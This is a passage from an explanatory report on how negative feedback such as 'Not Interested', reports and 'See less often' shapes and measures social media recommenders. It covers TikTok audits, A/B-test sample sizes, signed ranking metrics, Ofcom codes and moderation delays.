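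The main experiment had fifteen runs, five for each of three topics. Skipping videos and choosing "Not Interested" both reduced how much of the topic appeared in the feed over time. "Not Interested" reduced it significantly more than skipping in ten runs, and the other five showed no clear difference.

TikTok users often describe a less responsive feed. In *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, Vera and Ghosh (2025) interviewed 14 current and former users who were trying to avoid certain content, and most had little success. Nine scrolled past it quickly, and only two used "Not Interested", which they had found hard to locate. The button is in the "Share" menu, or appears after a long press on the video.

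These accounts are compatible with the experiment, though they may seem to contradict it. Skipping cut cooking videos by nearly half, but about one video in six was still about cooking, so a person who wanted none might reasonably conclude that skipping doesn't work. The interviews can't show how common the problem is, because Vera and Ghosh recruited people who had it.

*Martwisz się o zdrowie?* (2023), by the Polish digital-rights group Fundacja Panoptykon, followed one woman's Facebook feed for almost two months and concluded that the buttons for limiting unwanted content don't work. The same caution applies here, because one person's feed can't show what she would have seen if she had never pressed the buttons.

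### Is it a failure if the topic comes back?

In the last phase, Kaplan and colleagues had some accounts stop objecting and watch every video on the topic again, while otherwise identical accounts kept skipping or pressing "Not Interested". They counted a "relapse" when the account that resumed watching got significantly more videos on the topic than the one that kept objecting.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
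|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* reports that a topic may return within minutes after people stop pressing "Not Interested", but the accounts in the experiment had also started watching every video on the topic. No accounts stopped pressing the button and just skipped the videos, so the experiment doesn't show whether the topic would have returned if the accounts hadn't watched them.

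If someone gives up cooking videos in January and enjoys them again in March, the recommender should bring them back. Ignoring renewed interest would be as unresponsive as ignoring objections. But if someone is trying to stop gambling, watching a few betting videos in a weak moment doesn't cancel their earlier decision. The two people may leave identical logs, so a recommender that relies on viewing will respond wrongly to one of them.

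One solution is a setting that stays in effect until the user changes it. TikTok lets users filter out videos by keyword, but two of Vera and Ghosh's interviewees found that the filter removed only videos with those exact words. One had blocked "wedding", "bride" and several related terms but still got similar videos under other hashtags.

The researchers could have helped settle whether TikTok retains objections by having a new account start watching the topic when the old accounts resumed watching it. If the topic had then grown faster in the old accounts' feeds, this would suggest that TikTok had kept a record of their earlier interest, which overrode the objections. If it had grown equally fast in both, TikTok would have inferred the old accounts' interest afresh from their new viewing.

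Sports betting may have had few relapses because accounts were shown few betting videos, not necessarily because TikTok is more careful with gambling. An ordinary feed had about three betting videos in 200, compared with 17 about cooking. Relapses may also have been rarer after "Not Interested" because the button left fewer videos on the topic to resume watching, whether or not TikTok still took the objection into account.

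Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't work as labeled is a "dark pattern", a deceptive design that violates the European Union's Digital Services Act. The experiment supports that charge only if the label "Not Interested" implies that a topic will stay out of users' feeds even after they start watching it again. TikTok had not replied to the outlet's request for comment by publication.

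### Nobody seems to have tested the report button

No published audit appears to measure whether reporting a video changes the reporter's own feed. Mozilla tested other controls, as did Liu and colleagues, and Kaplan and colleagues list reporting among the actions they chose not to simulate.

Tests of child-safety tools come closest to showing whether the feed changes after someone objects. Fairplay's *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children, safety tools testing reveals* (2025) rated 64% of the tools tested as ineffective and only 17% as working the way Meta describes. A later test, described by the Social Science Research Council, covered 86 features on four platforms and found that 51 were broken, buried in settings or missing. Its testers checked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it, not whether a report led to fewer similar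 recommendations.

Some people report videos to change their feeds. One of Vera and Ghosh's interviewees reported videos that seemed bigoted, believing this would train TikTok to show fewer of them. But one of Mozilla's participants said that content reported as misleading or spam was back the next day.

Scripted accounts are a poor way to find out who is right, because their false reports would waste moderators' time and might get innocent creators punished. Liu and colleagues worried that even their scripted accounts' dislikes could cost creators some advertising income. A platform could avoid these harms by adapting Google's simulation. It would split each simulated history into one branch with a report and one without, then compare the next recommendations, without sending any report to a moderator.

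## How can reports show whether a ranking change made things better or worse?

A platform can judge a change to the ranking itself with an A/B test that compares the reports from each group.

### Running the test

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Assign users at random to the current ranking or the new one, and keep them there for the whole test.
2. Log every impression and every report in both groups.
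3. Compare the report rates, and calculate how much of the difference could be due to chance.
4. Have reviewers check a random sample of reported items from each group, without telling them which group an item came from.

The review is necessary because a report may concern violating content or merely unwanted content. Suppose a test produces these results.

| | Current ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
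| Reports | 10,000 | 10,500 |
| Share of sampled reports that reviewers uphold | 20% | 15% |
| Estimated reports of real violations | 2,000 | 1,575 |

Reports rose by 5%, but reports of real violations fell by 21%. The new ranking seems to show people more permitted content that they object to, which may still be a reason not to launch it. Reviewers also have to check enough reports to distinguish a real change from chance. If they checked 500 from each group, the difference between 20% and 15% would be barely statistically significant.

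Moderation can make the two rankings look more alike than they are. If people in one group report a scam and moderators remove it, it disappears from the other group's feeds too.

The report rate usually serves as a guardrail metric. A team that wants to increase watch time might agree in advance not to launch a change that raises the report rate by more than 5%. The Integrity Institute, an organisation for people who work on platform safety, says in its response to the UK communications regulator Ofcom that platforms often judge A/B tests by business measures. It says that tests meant to assess risk should also include the prevalence of harmful content, predicted exposure to it, or user reports.

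### Reports per impression, per user or per hour

A ranking change can alter how many posts people see and how long they stay, so whether the report rate appears to rise or fall can depend on the denominator. For example, a new ranking that favours short posts might be tested on two groups of a million users.

| | Current ranking | New ranking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 100 million | 120 million | +20% |
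| Hours spent | 2 million | 2.2 million | +10% |
| Reports | 10,000 | 11,000 | +10% |
| Reports per 10,000 impressions | 1.00 | 0.92 | −8% |
| Reports per 1,000 users | 10 | 11 | +10% |
| Reports per 1,000 hours | 5 | 5 | 0% |

The new ranking looks better by reports per impression, worse by reports per user and no different by reports per hour. All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The rate per impression measures how often a post is reported when it is shown, while the rate per user measures how many posts the average person reports.

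The rate per user is the safest basis for a launch decision, because the new ranking can change all of these denominators except the number of users assigned to each group. That number should include people who stopped using the app. Otherwise, a change that drove away the most upset users could appear to reduce reports. The rate per impression still helps explain the result. Here it suggests that reports rose because people saw more posts, not because the average post got worse.

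### How many impressions the test needs

Because reports are rare, a test needs a huge number of impressions to detect a small change. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the report rates under the two rankings, the number of impressions needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size, which is the usual standard. If the report rate rises by 5%, from 1 in 10,000 to 1.05 in 10,000, then

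*n* = 7.84 × 0.000205 ÷ 0.000005² ≈ 64 million.

With 64 million impressions per group, the team would expect about 6,400 reports under the current ranking and 6,750 under the new one. Chance alone typically makes two such totals differ by around 115, so a real difference of this size can usually be detected.

| Rise in the report rate | Impressions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4.3 million |
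| 10% | 16 million |
| 5% | 64 million |
| 1% | 1.6 billion |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many impressions. At the same starting rate, detecting a 1.75% fall, like the one Yu and colleagues measured at TikTok, would take about 500 million impressions per group.

Even these figures are too low, because the formula treats every impression as a separate chance of a report, when in fact a few people file many of the reports. Suppose 64,000 people see 1,000 posts each and file an average of one report per ten people. If one person in 100 files ten reports and everyone else files none, the average is the same, but each frequent reporter assigned by chance to a group adds ten reports to its total.

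To correct for this, the team can multiply *n* by the ratio of the variance to the mean of reports per person. In this example, the variance is 0.99 and the mean is 0.1, so the test needs 9.9 times as many impressions, or about 640 million per group. Clustering like this is realistic, at least over long periods. On Bluesky, people who reported anything in 2025 filed an average of eight reports each.

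Some teams might block a launch only if the report rate rises by a statistically significant amount, but a small test will rarely detect a rise. With 6.4 million independent impressions per group, a test has only about a 14% chance of detecting a 5% rise. A better rule is to launch only if the confidence interval for the change lies entirely below the guardrail's limit, so that a test can't pass just because it was too small to give a clear result.

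An average can also hide a large change for a minority. Cunningham and colleagues note that a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. Detecting the 1% average change takes about 1.6 billion impressions per experimental group. If the team knows which tenth to look at, it needs only about 16 million impressions per group from those users, which it would get from about 160 million impressions overall. However, checking dozens of subgroups without a prior reason will produce false alarms.

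### Getting more from few reports

A team can pool reports with other objections, such as hides, blocks and "not interested". If the combined rate is 1 in 1,000 impressions, detecting a 5% change takes about 6.4 million independent impressions, instead of the 64 million needed for reports alone. But pooling helps only if the signals move together. If reports make up a tenth of the pool and only reports rise by 5%, the pooled rate rises by 0.5%. Detecting that would take about 630 million impressions, nearly ten times as many as are needed for reports alone.

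A longer test also collects more data, but the extra impressions help less if the same few people keep filing most of the reports, so adding new users is usually better. Longer tests are still valuable for measuring effects that build up slowly and for including reports that arrive late. According to Cunningham and colleagues, some platforms keep a *holdback* group that doesn't receive a team's new features, and compare it with other users over six to twelve months.

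*Predicted reports* can reduce the number of impressions needed far more. If a model estimates the chance of a report for each impression, the team can compare the average prediction in each group instead of waiting for people to report. Suppose the predictions average 1 in 10,000, with a standard deviation of 2 in 10,000. Detecting a 5% change in that average takes only about 25,000 impressions, if the impressions are independent.

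A test based on a model's predicted reports does not measure what people actually do. If the ranking uses the same model to avoid posts that are likely to be reported, it will tend to pick posts whose risk the model has underestimated, so the average prediction will fall by more than the true risk does. A team can reduce this problem by using a separate model for evaluation and checking its predictions against actual reports.

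Reviewers can also grade reported items by severity, so that a rise in reports of threats isn't hidden by complaints about spam. Severity can change even if frequency stays the same. In a 2020 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, recent changes to Instagram had reduced the severity of the bullying people said they experienced, but not how common it was.

Instead of waiting for reports, platforms can ask people directly. Meta has asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had experienced problems such as bullying, nudity or misinformation in the previous seven days. Such surveys can reach people who never report anything, though some of them won't answer a survey either. Narrow questions work better than broad ones ("a narrow scope works," as one platform at the workshop put it), because most ranking changes have too small an effect on general satisfaction to detect reliably.

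### Testing a model on past data

Before a live test, engineers usually test a new model *offline*, on interactions they kept out of its training data. This lets them reject bad ideas without showing them to users. According to the Integrity Institute, Google Search eliminates 190 changes through its quality assessments for every one it tests on real people.

Standard offline measures don't account for objections. One such measure is the share of the items a person liked that appear in the model's top recommendations. Items the person disliked and items they never saw both count as zero, so the score is the same whether the model recommends a video the person has rejected or an unseen one they might enjoy.

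*What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Kim, Hwang and Park, 2026) proposes *signed metrics* to correct this. A liked item counts as +1, an unseen item as 0 and a disliked item as −γ, where γ is a penalty the engineers choose. When γ is 0, the signed metrics are the same as the standard ones.

Suppose a person liked two of the test items and disliked two others, and two models each recommend five items.

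| Position | Discount | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Liked | Liked |
| 2 | 0.63 | Unseen | Disliked |
| 3 | 0.50 | Liked | Liked |
| 4 | 0.43 | Unseen | Unseen |
| 5 | 0.39 | Unseen | Disliked |

*NDCG*, a common measure of ranking quality, gives less credit to items further down the list. It multiplies each item's value by a discount of 1 ÷ log₂(position + 1), adds up the results, and divides this sum by the sum for an ideal list. Here an ideal list puts both liked items first and keeps the disliked ones out of the top five, so its sum is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63.

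Both models have an ordinary NDCG of 1.5 ÷ 1.63 = 0.92. With γ = 1, the signed version is still 0.92 for Model A, but for Model B it is

(1 − 0.63 + 0.50 − 0.39) ÷ 1.63 = 0.30.

The size of the penalty, γ, can change which model scores higher. A third model that recommended one liked item, in first place, and four unseen ones would score 0.61 whatever the penalty. That would be higher than Model B's score with γ = 1, but lower than the 0.76 Model B would get with γ = 0.25. Kim and colleagues suggest a penalty above 1 for news feeds and advertising, where bad experiences do more harm, and below 1 where discovering new things matters more.

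They then compared ten recommender models on five public datasets. Six of the models were *sign-aware*, meaning they were trained on both likes and dislikes, and the other four ignored dislikes. The best model changed on four of the five datasets.

| Dataset | Best by ordinary NDCG | Best by signed NDCG (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon CDs | XSimGCL (ignores dislikes) | SiReN (sign-aware) |
| Amazon music | GFormer (ignores dislikes) | SDCGCL (sign-aware) |
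| Epinions product reviews | XSimGCL (ignores dislikes) | SDCGCL (sign-aware) |
| KuaiRand videos | GFormer (ignores dislikes) | Pone-GNN (sign-aware) |
| KuaiRec videos | SIGformer (sign-aware) | SIGformer (sign-aware) |

On KuaiRand, SiReN had the worst ordinary NDCG of all ten models but tied for the second-best signed score, so an engineer who looked only at ordinary NDCG would have rejected it first.

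Training on dislikes didn't guarantee that a model would rank liked items above disliked ones, however. Kim and colleagues also measured how often each sign-aware model ranked an item a person liked above one the same person disliked. Guessing would get this right 50% of the time. On every dataset except KuaiRec, the models got it right only about 46% to 63% of the time. They had learned something about what people disliked, but their final scores, calculated as dot products, made little use of it. When the researchers added a component to SIGformer that used this information, its signed NDCG improved on four datasets, while its ordinary NDCG stayed within 5% of its earlier value.

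In the rating datasets, they counted any rating below four stars as a dislike, even a mild three. On KuaiRand, they used clicks to separate liked from disliked videos, although the data also include deliberate objections. The results therefore show that models confuse more and less appealing items, but not how often models recommend something a person would report.

Kim and colleagues also misread some negative scores by taking a signed NDCG below zero to mean that a model ranks disliked items above liked ones. On KuaiRand, SIGformer scored −0.007 even though it ranked the liked item above the disliked one about 54% of the time. The dataset has 1.25 disliked videos for every liked one, so a model that slightly favours liked videos can still recommend more disliked ones.

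No offline metric can measure how people would have reacted to items they never saw. A new model might recommend many unseen videos that people would hate, and a signed metric would count them all as zero. The metric is useful for choosing which models to test live, but it can't replace the live test.

### Using "See less often" to interpret other behaviour

Objections can also help a team interpret more common actions, such as clicks and replies. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) wanted to estimate the probability that a person valued a Twitter notification recommending tweets, given everything the person did with it. Nobody can observe value directly, so they used "See less often", a button in the notifications tab, as an *anchor*, an action whose relation to value they assumed they knew.

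Their main assumption was that nobody who pressed "See less often" valued the notification:

P(valued | pressed "See less often") = 0.

This makes it possible to estimate value from how often the button follows another action. For notifications that people clicked, for example,

share that drew a "See less often" = share not valued × chance of pressing the button when a notification isn't valued.

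Suppose people press the button on 1.4% of all the notifications they click and on 4% of the unwanted ones they click. Then 1.4 ÷ 4 = 35% of clicked notifications are unwanted, and a click is a good sign. If people press the button on only 2% of all unwanted notifications, clicked or not, using that rate instead would make the share appear to be 1.4 ÷ 2 = 70%, and a click would look like a bad sign. The rate can be higher for clicked notifications because people often click to find out what a notification is about before deciding that they don't want it.

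These numbers are invented, but Milli and colleagues found much the same reversal in three days of Twitter data.

| Action | Estimated probability of value, ignoring that people click or open first | Estimated probability of value, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| Click the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watch a video | 25% | 77% |
| Reply | 57% | 93% |
| Like | 67% | 95% |
| Retweet | 72% | 96% |
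| Quote the tweet | 100% | 100% |

The starting assumption was 50%, so the first version of the model treated clicks and video views as evidence against value. The second version also handled combinations of actions. Spending a long time in the app was strong evidence of value if the person had opened the app from the notification (91%), and weaker evidence if they were already in it (64%).

The method also assumes that, whatever else a person did, their chance of pressing the button depends on whether they valued the notification. It assumes that pressing the button doesn't influence the other recorded actions and is equally good evidence whether or not the person clicked first. Milli and colleagues also assumed that people valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen.

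The main assumption can fail because people may press "See less often" to complain about frequency. Someone could value a notification about an election result but press the button because it was the fifth notification that evening. The method can allow for a small share of such cases, but the researchers set that share to zero. Reports could also serve as an anchor, though they would be rarer than presses of "See less often".

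Some of the estimates are doubtful too. People often quote a tweet to mock it, so the estimated 100% chance that they valued it is hard to believe. The 93% for replies also looks high, given that Epstein and colleagues found almost no link between people's values and the posts they replied to on X. The two studies measured different things, and a person may value an argument, so the results depend heavily on the definition of "value".

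Milli and colleagues checked only whether the order of the actions looked reasonable. They didn't publish a live test, and they left out engagement results because they wanted to measure something other than engagement. They suggest comparing the estimates with surveys, and revising the measure if more users complain or leave after a platform starts using it. A team could also compare the average estimated value in the two groups of an A/B test, which would use every recorded action rather than only the rare objections. The result would be only as reliable as the method's assumptions, and Milli and colleagues tested the method on notifications, not the main feed.

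### Do negative signals improve retention?

Platforms care about *retention*, whether people keep coming back, and may accept a short-term loss of engagement to improve it. Cunningham and colleagues don't report any experiment showing that using negative feedback in ranking increases retention. The case for it has two parts.

Negative feedback helps to identify poor content. Platforms at the workshop had found that signals such as downvotes and the X on a post can be as good as likes and shares at predicting an item's quality or users' answers to surveys about it. In 2022, Facebook tested a ranking model that used this lightweight feedback to predict dislikes. Users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%.

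Ranking by quality often increases retention in the long run, as the workshop participants generally believed. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube saw a similar delay when it ranked sensational, tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

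So negative feedback may improve retention by improving quality, but neither long-run experiment tested negative feedback itself, and the Facebook test that did use it has no published retention result. The most influential terms in Facebook's long experiment dealt with clickbait and pages full of adverts, which users may not object to in the same way as an upsetting post.

The delays also show why a guardrail is useful. A typical launch test of one or two weeks would probably have favoured Facebook's weaker quality controls and counted against YouTube's stronger ones. If reports or other objections had conflicted with the engagement results during those weeks, the teams could have had a reason to run the tests longer.

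### What Ofcom asks platforms to measure

The UK's official guidance on complying with the Online Safety Act 2023 now includes measuring the safety effects of ranking changes. This measure, in Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), applies to services that test recommender changes on their users and have a medium or high risk of at least two of nine kinds of illegal harm, such as terrorism, hate and intimate image abuse.

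These services should collect safety metrics for every such test, so that they can tell whether the change would make UK users more likely to encounter illegal content. The metrics should include, or be equivalent to:

- the number of items that the service identifies as illegal, or as breaking its corresponding rules, after a complaint made during the test
- the number of times it showed each of those items
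- the number of different users who saw each one.

Counting impressions of illegal videos is better than counting reports. Once a complaint has led moderators to an illegal video, the log shows how often each version of the ranking displayed it, including to people who didn't complain. If the current ranking showed 15 illegal videos a total of 20,000 times and the new one showed ten a total of 50,000 times, the new ranking would look better by number of videos but much worse by impressions. However, impression totals can still be unreliable because a single viral video could account for most of them. Both metrics also leave out illegal content that nobody complained about, so harm could rise even as complaints fall.

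The test has to run long enough for complaints to come in, though the code doesn't set a minimum length. The service should also keep a log of each version it tested, the results and the version it chose, and staff should consult it when they plan later changes. The measure doesn't require the service to choose the safer version, but the log would make it harder for the service to claim that nobody knew about the risk.

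A separate measure in Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* covers large services whose recommenders children can use, if the service has a medium or high risk of at least two kinds of harmful content other than bullying. These services should let children give negative feedback on recommended items, without showing other users who gave it or how many people did. They should then keep that item out of the child's feed and make similar content less likely to appear. The measure applies to every UK user whom the service hasn't confirmed to be an adult through highly effective age checks.

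The rule about the item itself is easy to check. Kuaishou's 2022 feed would have failed it, since some people saw videos again after flagging them. The rule about similar content is vaguer, because the code doesn't specify how similar the content has to be or how much less likely it should be to appear. Checking it would take a controlled comparison, such as Kaplan and colleagues' test with cloned TikTok accounts.

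Neither measure is strictly mandatory. According to the UK government's *Explanatory memorandum* on an earlier set of amendments, services may use other methods if they can show these are equally effective, but a service that follows all the relevant measures counts as complying with its duties. The first illegal-content codes took effect in March 2025 and the children's code in July.

The wording described here comes from drafts in which Ofcom combined the existing codes with amendments that were still pending. One set of changes to the illegal-content codes took effect on 30 September 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications published draft consolidated illegal content codes of practice*.

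Ofcom announced further changes on 16 November 2026. Its *Statement* (2026) says certain services should remove illegal content from children's recommender feeds. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, explains that this includes protecting children from suspected illegal content while the service assesses it. Neither summary mentions a change to the measures on safety metrics or negative feedback. Parliament has 40 days to object to the amendments, which take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them, so they can't come into force before January 2027.

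## How late do reports arrive, and what does the delay cost?

Nobody can report a video until the recommender has shown it to someone, so some of the harm happens before the first report. While the platform takes time to act on reports, more people see the video. Recent videos also seem less harmful than they are because their reports haven't arrived yet.

### Five stages of delay

1. *Posting to first exposure* can take about a minute. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, repeatedly checked the view counts of about 22,000 tweets and found that views came fastest 72 seconds after posting, on average.
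2. *Exposure to report* is the least documented stage. No platform appears to publish how long people take to report what they have seen.
3. *Report to review* varies enormously. The monitoring group digiQ looked at notices of illegal hate speech from ordinary users. The median time to assess them was 41 days on Facebook and half an hour on TikTok, according to INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*.
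4. *Review to removal* rarely has a figure of its own. Most platforms reported a median of under 24 hours from notice to action in 2024, as Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*.
5. *Removal to the next training run* can take up to a week or a month, depending on how often the company retrains its model.

Platforms that signed the EU's code on hate speech agreed to review at least half of the notices from monitoring organisations within 24 hours. They exceeded this target in the European Commission's "mystery shopping" exercise, reviewing 57.7% of 3,356 notices in time, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026). But these notices came from organisations with expertise in hate speech, so ordinary users may wait longer.

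### From posting to removal in the EU's database

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must submit a record of each moderation decision to a public database. The record includes the dates of the post and the decision, but not the date of any report, so it gives only the total length of the first four stages. Truong and colleagues analysed the 2024 decisions that platforms explicitly based on illegality.

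| Platform | Decisions | Expected time from posting to removal |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

These numbers understate the delays because they come from fitted curves that give too little weight to the longest ones. YouTube's overall delay was 48 times TikTok's, but the two platforms handled different mixes of cases. Copyright cases made up 92% of YouTube's decisions and had an expected delay of 276 days, perhaps because rights holders often find old videos. For hate speech, the delay was 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok.

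Platforms say they usually act within a day of a notice, so Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay comes before anyone reports the content or a system detects it. If so, faster moderation could shorten the delay only slightly. Researchers could confirm this only if the database included the date of the first notice.

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined platforms' records of moderation decisions from the second half of 2025. They considered it implausible that X had handled practically every case on the day of posting without any automation, as its records implied. Pinterest's median time from posting to decision was 372 days. X also submitted its records late, a median of 31 days after the decisions.

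### How much of the audience has already seen it?

An item's *half-life* is the time it takes to get half of its views. If the remaining views halve again in each further half-life, removal after *t* hours leaves this share of the audience already exposed:

share already seen = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is the half-life in hours. With a half-life of six hours, removal after 24 hours comes four half-lives too late, and 1 − 1/16 = 94% of the views have already happened.

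Pfeffer and colleagues measured a median half-life of 79.5 minutes for tweets, based on views in the first 24 hours. The other half-lives below come from a 2023 compilation by S. M. Graffius, which Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) cite in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*.

| Platform | Half-life | Seen after 1 hour | Seen after 24 hours | Seen after 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
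| Twitter | 79.5 minutes | 41% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 33% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 3% | 56% | 99.7% |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | 0.3% | 8% | 42% |
| Pinterest | 3.75 months | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 4% |

A 24-hour deadline would therefore prevent most views of a typical YouTube video but hardly any of a typical tweet. Even after the 12 days that YouTube took to act on hate speech, 39% of the video's views would still be to come.

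The half-lives are rough, however. Graffius puts Twitter's at 24 minutes, less than a third of what Pfeffer and colleagues measured. The formula also overstates how much of a post's attention has passed after a long delay, because attention falls quickly at first and then slowly. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) tracked 2.6 million Facebook posts from news and entertainment pages. Posts took a median of three hours to get half of their engagement (likes, comments, shares and other reactions), but only 83.5% of engagement came within 48 hours, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025). With a three-hour half-life, the formula would give more than 99.9%.

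### Does removal within a day help?

Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, studied Facebook posts by 2,551 American news publishers around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They used daily records of which posts were still online to identify 10,811 that had disappeared. They estimated how much engagement each removal had prevented by using the average engagement curve of surviving posts from the same page.

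| Period | Posts removed individually | Predicted engagement prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 14 December to 3 January | 3,843 | 21.2% |
| 4 to 11 January | 1,171 | 25.8% |
| 12 to 15 January | 2,300 | 14.9% |

In the first period, the median removed post was last seen online 21 hours after it appeared. After 11 January, when Facebook announced that it would remove content containing the slogan "Stop the Steal", many older posts disappeared. Removing posts more than 30 hours after they appeared prevented only 0.6% of their predicted engagement.

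The daily checks cause two errors in opposite directions. A post could have stayed up for almost a day after its last sighting, so its removal may have prevented less engagement than estimated. But the checks could also miss posts that Facebook removed within hours, and those early removals prevent the most engagement. Edelson and colleagues later checked pages every two or six hours and still found that removals prevented only 24–30% of predicted engagement. Neither team could confirm who had removed a post or why.

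Schneider and Rizoiu are more hopeful about 24-hour removal. They modelled Twitter discussions in which each harmful post inspires further harmful posts. If a post directly inspires *n* others on average, and each of those does the same, the total including the original is 1 ÷ (1 − *n*). Removing every post after a fixed delay lowers *n* to a smaller number *m*, which prevents this share of the total:

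harm reduction = 1 − (1 − *n*) ÷ (1 − *m*).

They fitted the model to 479,051 posts with the hashtag #climatescam and 278,899 with #americafirst or #americansfirst. For #climatescam, the median *n* was 0.75. Removal after 24 hours lowers this to about 0.65, which prevents 14% of the posts that each harmful post directly inspires. The total falls by more, from 4 to about 2.8 (29%), because the prevented posts can't inspire others. For the other topic, where posts inspired fewer replies and reposts, the total fell by 13%.

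This result depends on attention declining slowly. The median half-life for #climatescam was only 7.5 minutes, so the simple formula would leave almost nothing to prevent after 24 hours, while Schneider and Rizoiu's curve leaves 14%. They also assume that moderators find every harmful follow-on post and remove it within the same time. They describe 24 hours as the EU's legal limit, but Truong and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act requires platforms to act "expeditiously" without setting a number of hours.

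Truong and colleagues simulated how illegal posts spread among 10,006 accounts connected by real Twitter follower links. They varied the average time to removal and compared each result with a simulation in which no posts were removed. Removing posts in under nine hours on average reduced views of illegal content by about 95% or more. When removal took one day on average, views fell by about 60%, and when it took more than 46 days, it had a negligible effect on the amount of illegal content in people's feeds.

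| Study | What it counts | Delay | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | Engagement with the removed posts | Median of at least 21 hours | 21% |
| Schneider and Rizoiu | Harmful follow-on posts | 24 hours | 13% or 29% |
| Truong and colleagues | Simulated views | 24 hours on average | About 60% |

The 60% fall in views is probably too high an estimate for a fast platform. The simulation appears to advance one day at a time, since it uses daily posting rates and measures removal delays in days. With an average delay of one day, each illegal post has a 63% chance of removal at every step, which is close to the fall in views. Simulated posts may therefore be removed before their audience sees them, whereas real tweets get half of their views within 80 minutes. The simulation also spreads posts only through followers, and recommendations to strangers could make real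 posts spread faster.

Goldstein and colleagues give the best evidence of how many fewer people see a post when it is removed, because they used observed engagement. They don't count follow-on posts, as Schneider and Rizoiu do, and removing a post late can still be worthwhile if it stops others from copying it.

### Why recent content looks clean

Delay also distorts measurement. Suppose a platform runs a four-day test, and each day's impressions eventually lead to 1,000 reports. Half of all reports arrive within a day of the impression, half of the rest within the next day, and so on. For simplicity, all of a day's impressions happen at the start of that day.

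| Day of the test | Age of impressions at the end | Share of reports that have arrived | Reports so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 days | 93.75% | 938 |
| 2 | 3 days | 87.5% | 875 |
| 3 | 2 days | 75% | 750 |
| 4 | 1 day | 50% | 500 |

The team counts 3,063 reports instead of 4,000 and might conclude that the content is getting safer every day.

If an A/B test misses the same proportion of reports in both groups, the ratio between them doesn't change, but it does if the new ranking affects how soon people report. People may report a gory video at once but a fraudulent shop only when their parcel fails to arrive. If the new ranking shows fewer gory videos and more fraudulent shops, half of its reports might take two days to arrive instead of one. With the same 4,000 eventual reports, the team would have counted only 2,189 by the end of the test, and the new ranking would seem to have cut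 reports by 29%.

Waiting seven days after each impression to count its reports would shrink this false improvement to 8%, but would also delay the launch decision by a week.

The same problem can affect research on moderation. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) found that platforms took an average of 458 days to act on posts from before the EU database opened in September 2023, but 3.9 days for later posts. They suggest that moderation had improved, perhaps because platforms were preparing for the new law. But their study appeared in April 2024, so it could not include later posts that platforms would take more than about half a year to act on.

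### Correcting for reports that haven't arrived

If a team knows how quickly reports arrive, it can estimate the final total. In the example, the shares that have arrived add up to 0.9375 + 0.875 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 3.0625 days' worth of reports. Dividing 3,063 by 3.0625 gives the correct 1,000 reports a day. Each group in an A/B test needs its own arrival curve, because using the old ranking's curve for both would preserve the false 29% improvement.

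A model that learns from individual impressions needs a similar correction, because it would otherwise treat every unreported impression as acceptable. The standard approach comes from advertising, where someone may click an advert today and buy the product next week. In 2014, Olivier Chapelle proposed training two models together, one to predict whether the person will ever buy and the other to predict how long after the click they will do so (*Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, 2019).

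Applied to reports, let *p* be the probability that an item will ever be reported, and let *S*(*t*) be the share of eventual reports that take longer than *t* days. There are two cases:

- If a report arrived after *t* days, its likelihood is *p* times the probability density of a delay of *t*.
- If no report has arrived after *t* days, the likelihood is (1 − *p*) + *p* × *S*(*t*).

The second case covers both an item that nobody will report and one whose report has not yet arrived. Training minimises the negative logarithm of these likelihoods. Chapelle assumed that delays follow an exponential curve, like the one in the four-day test, where *S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*).

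Suppose a new video has a 20% chance of ever being reported. If nobody has reported it after *t* days, the chance that someone still will is

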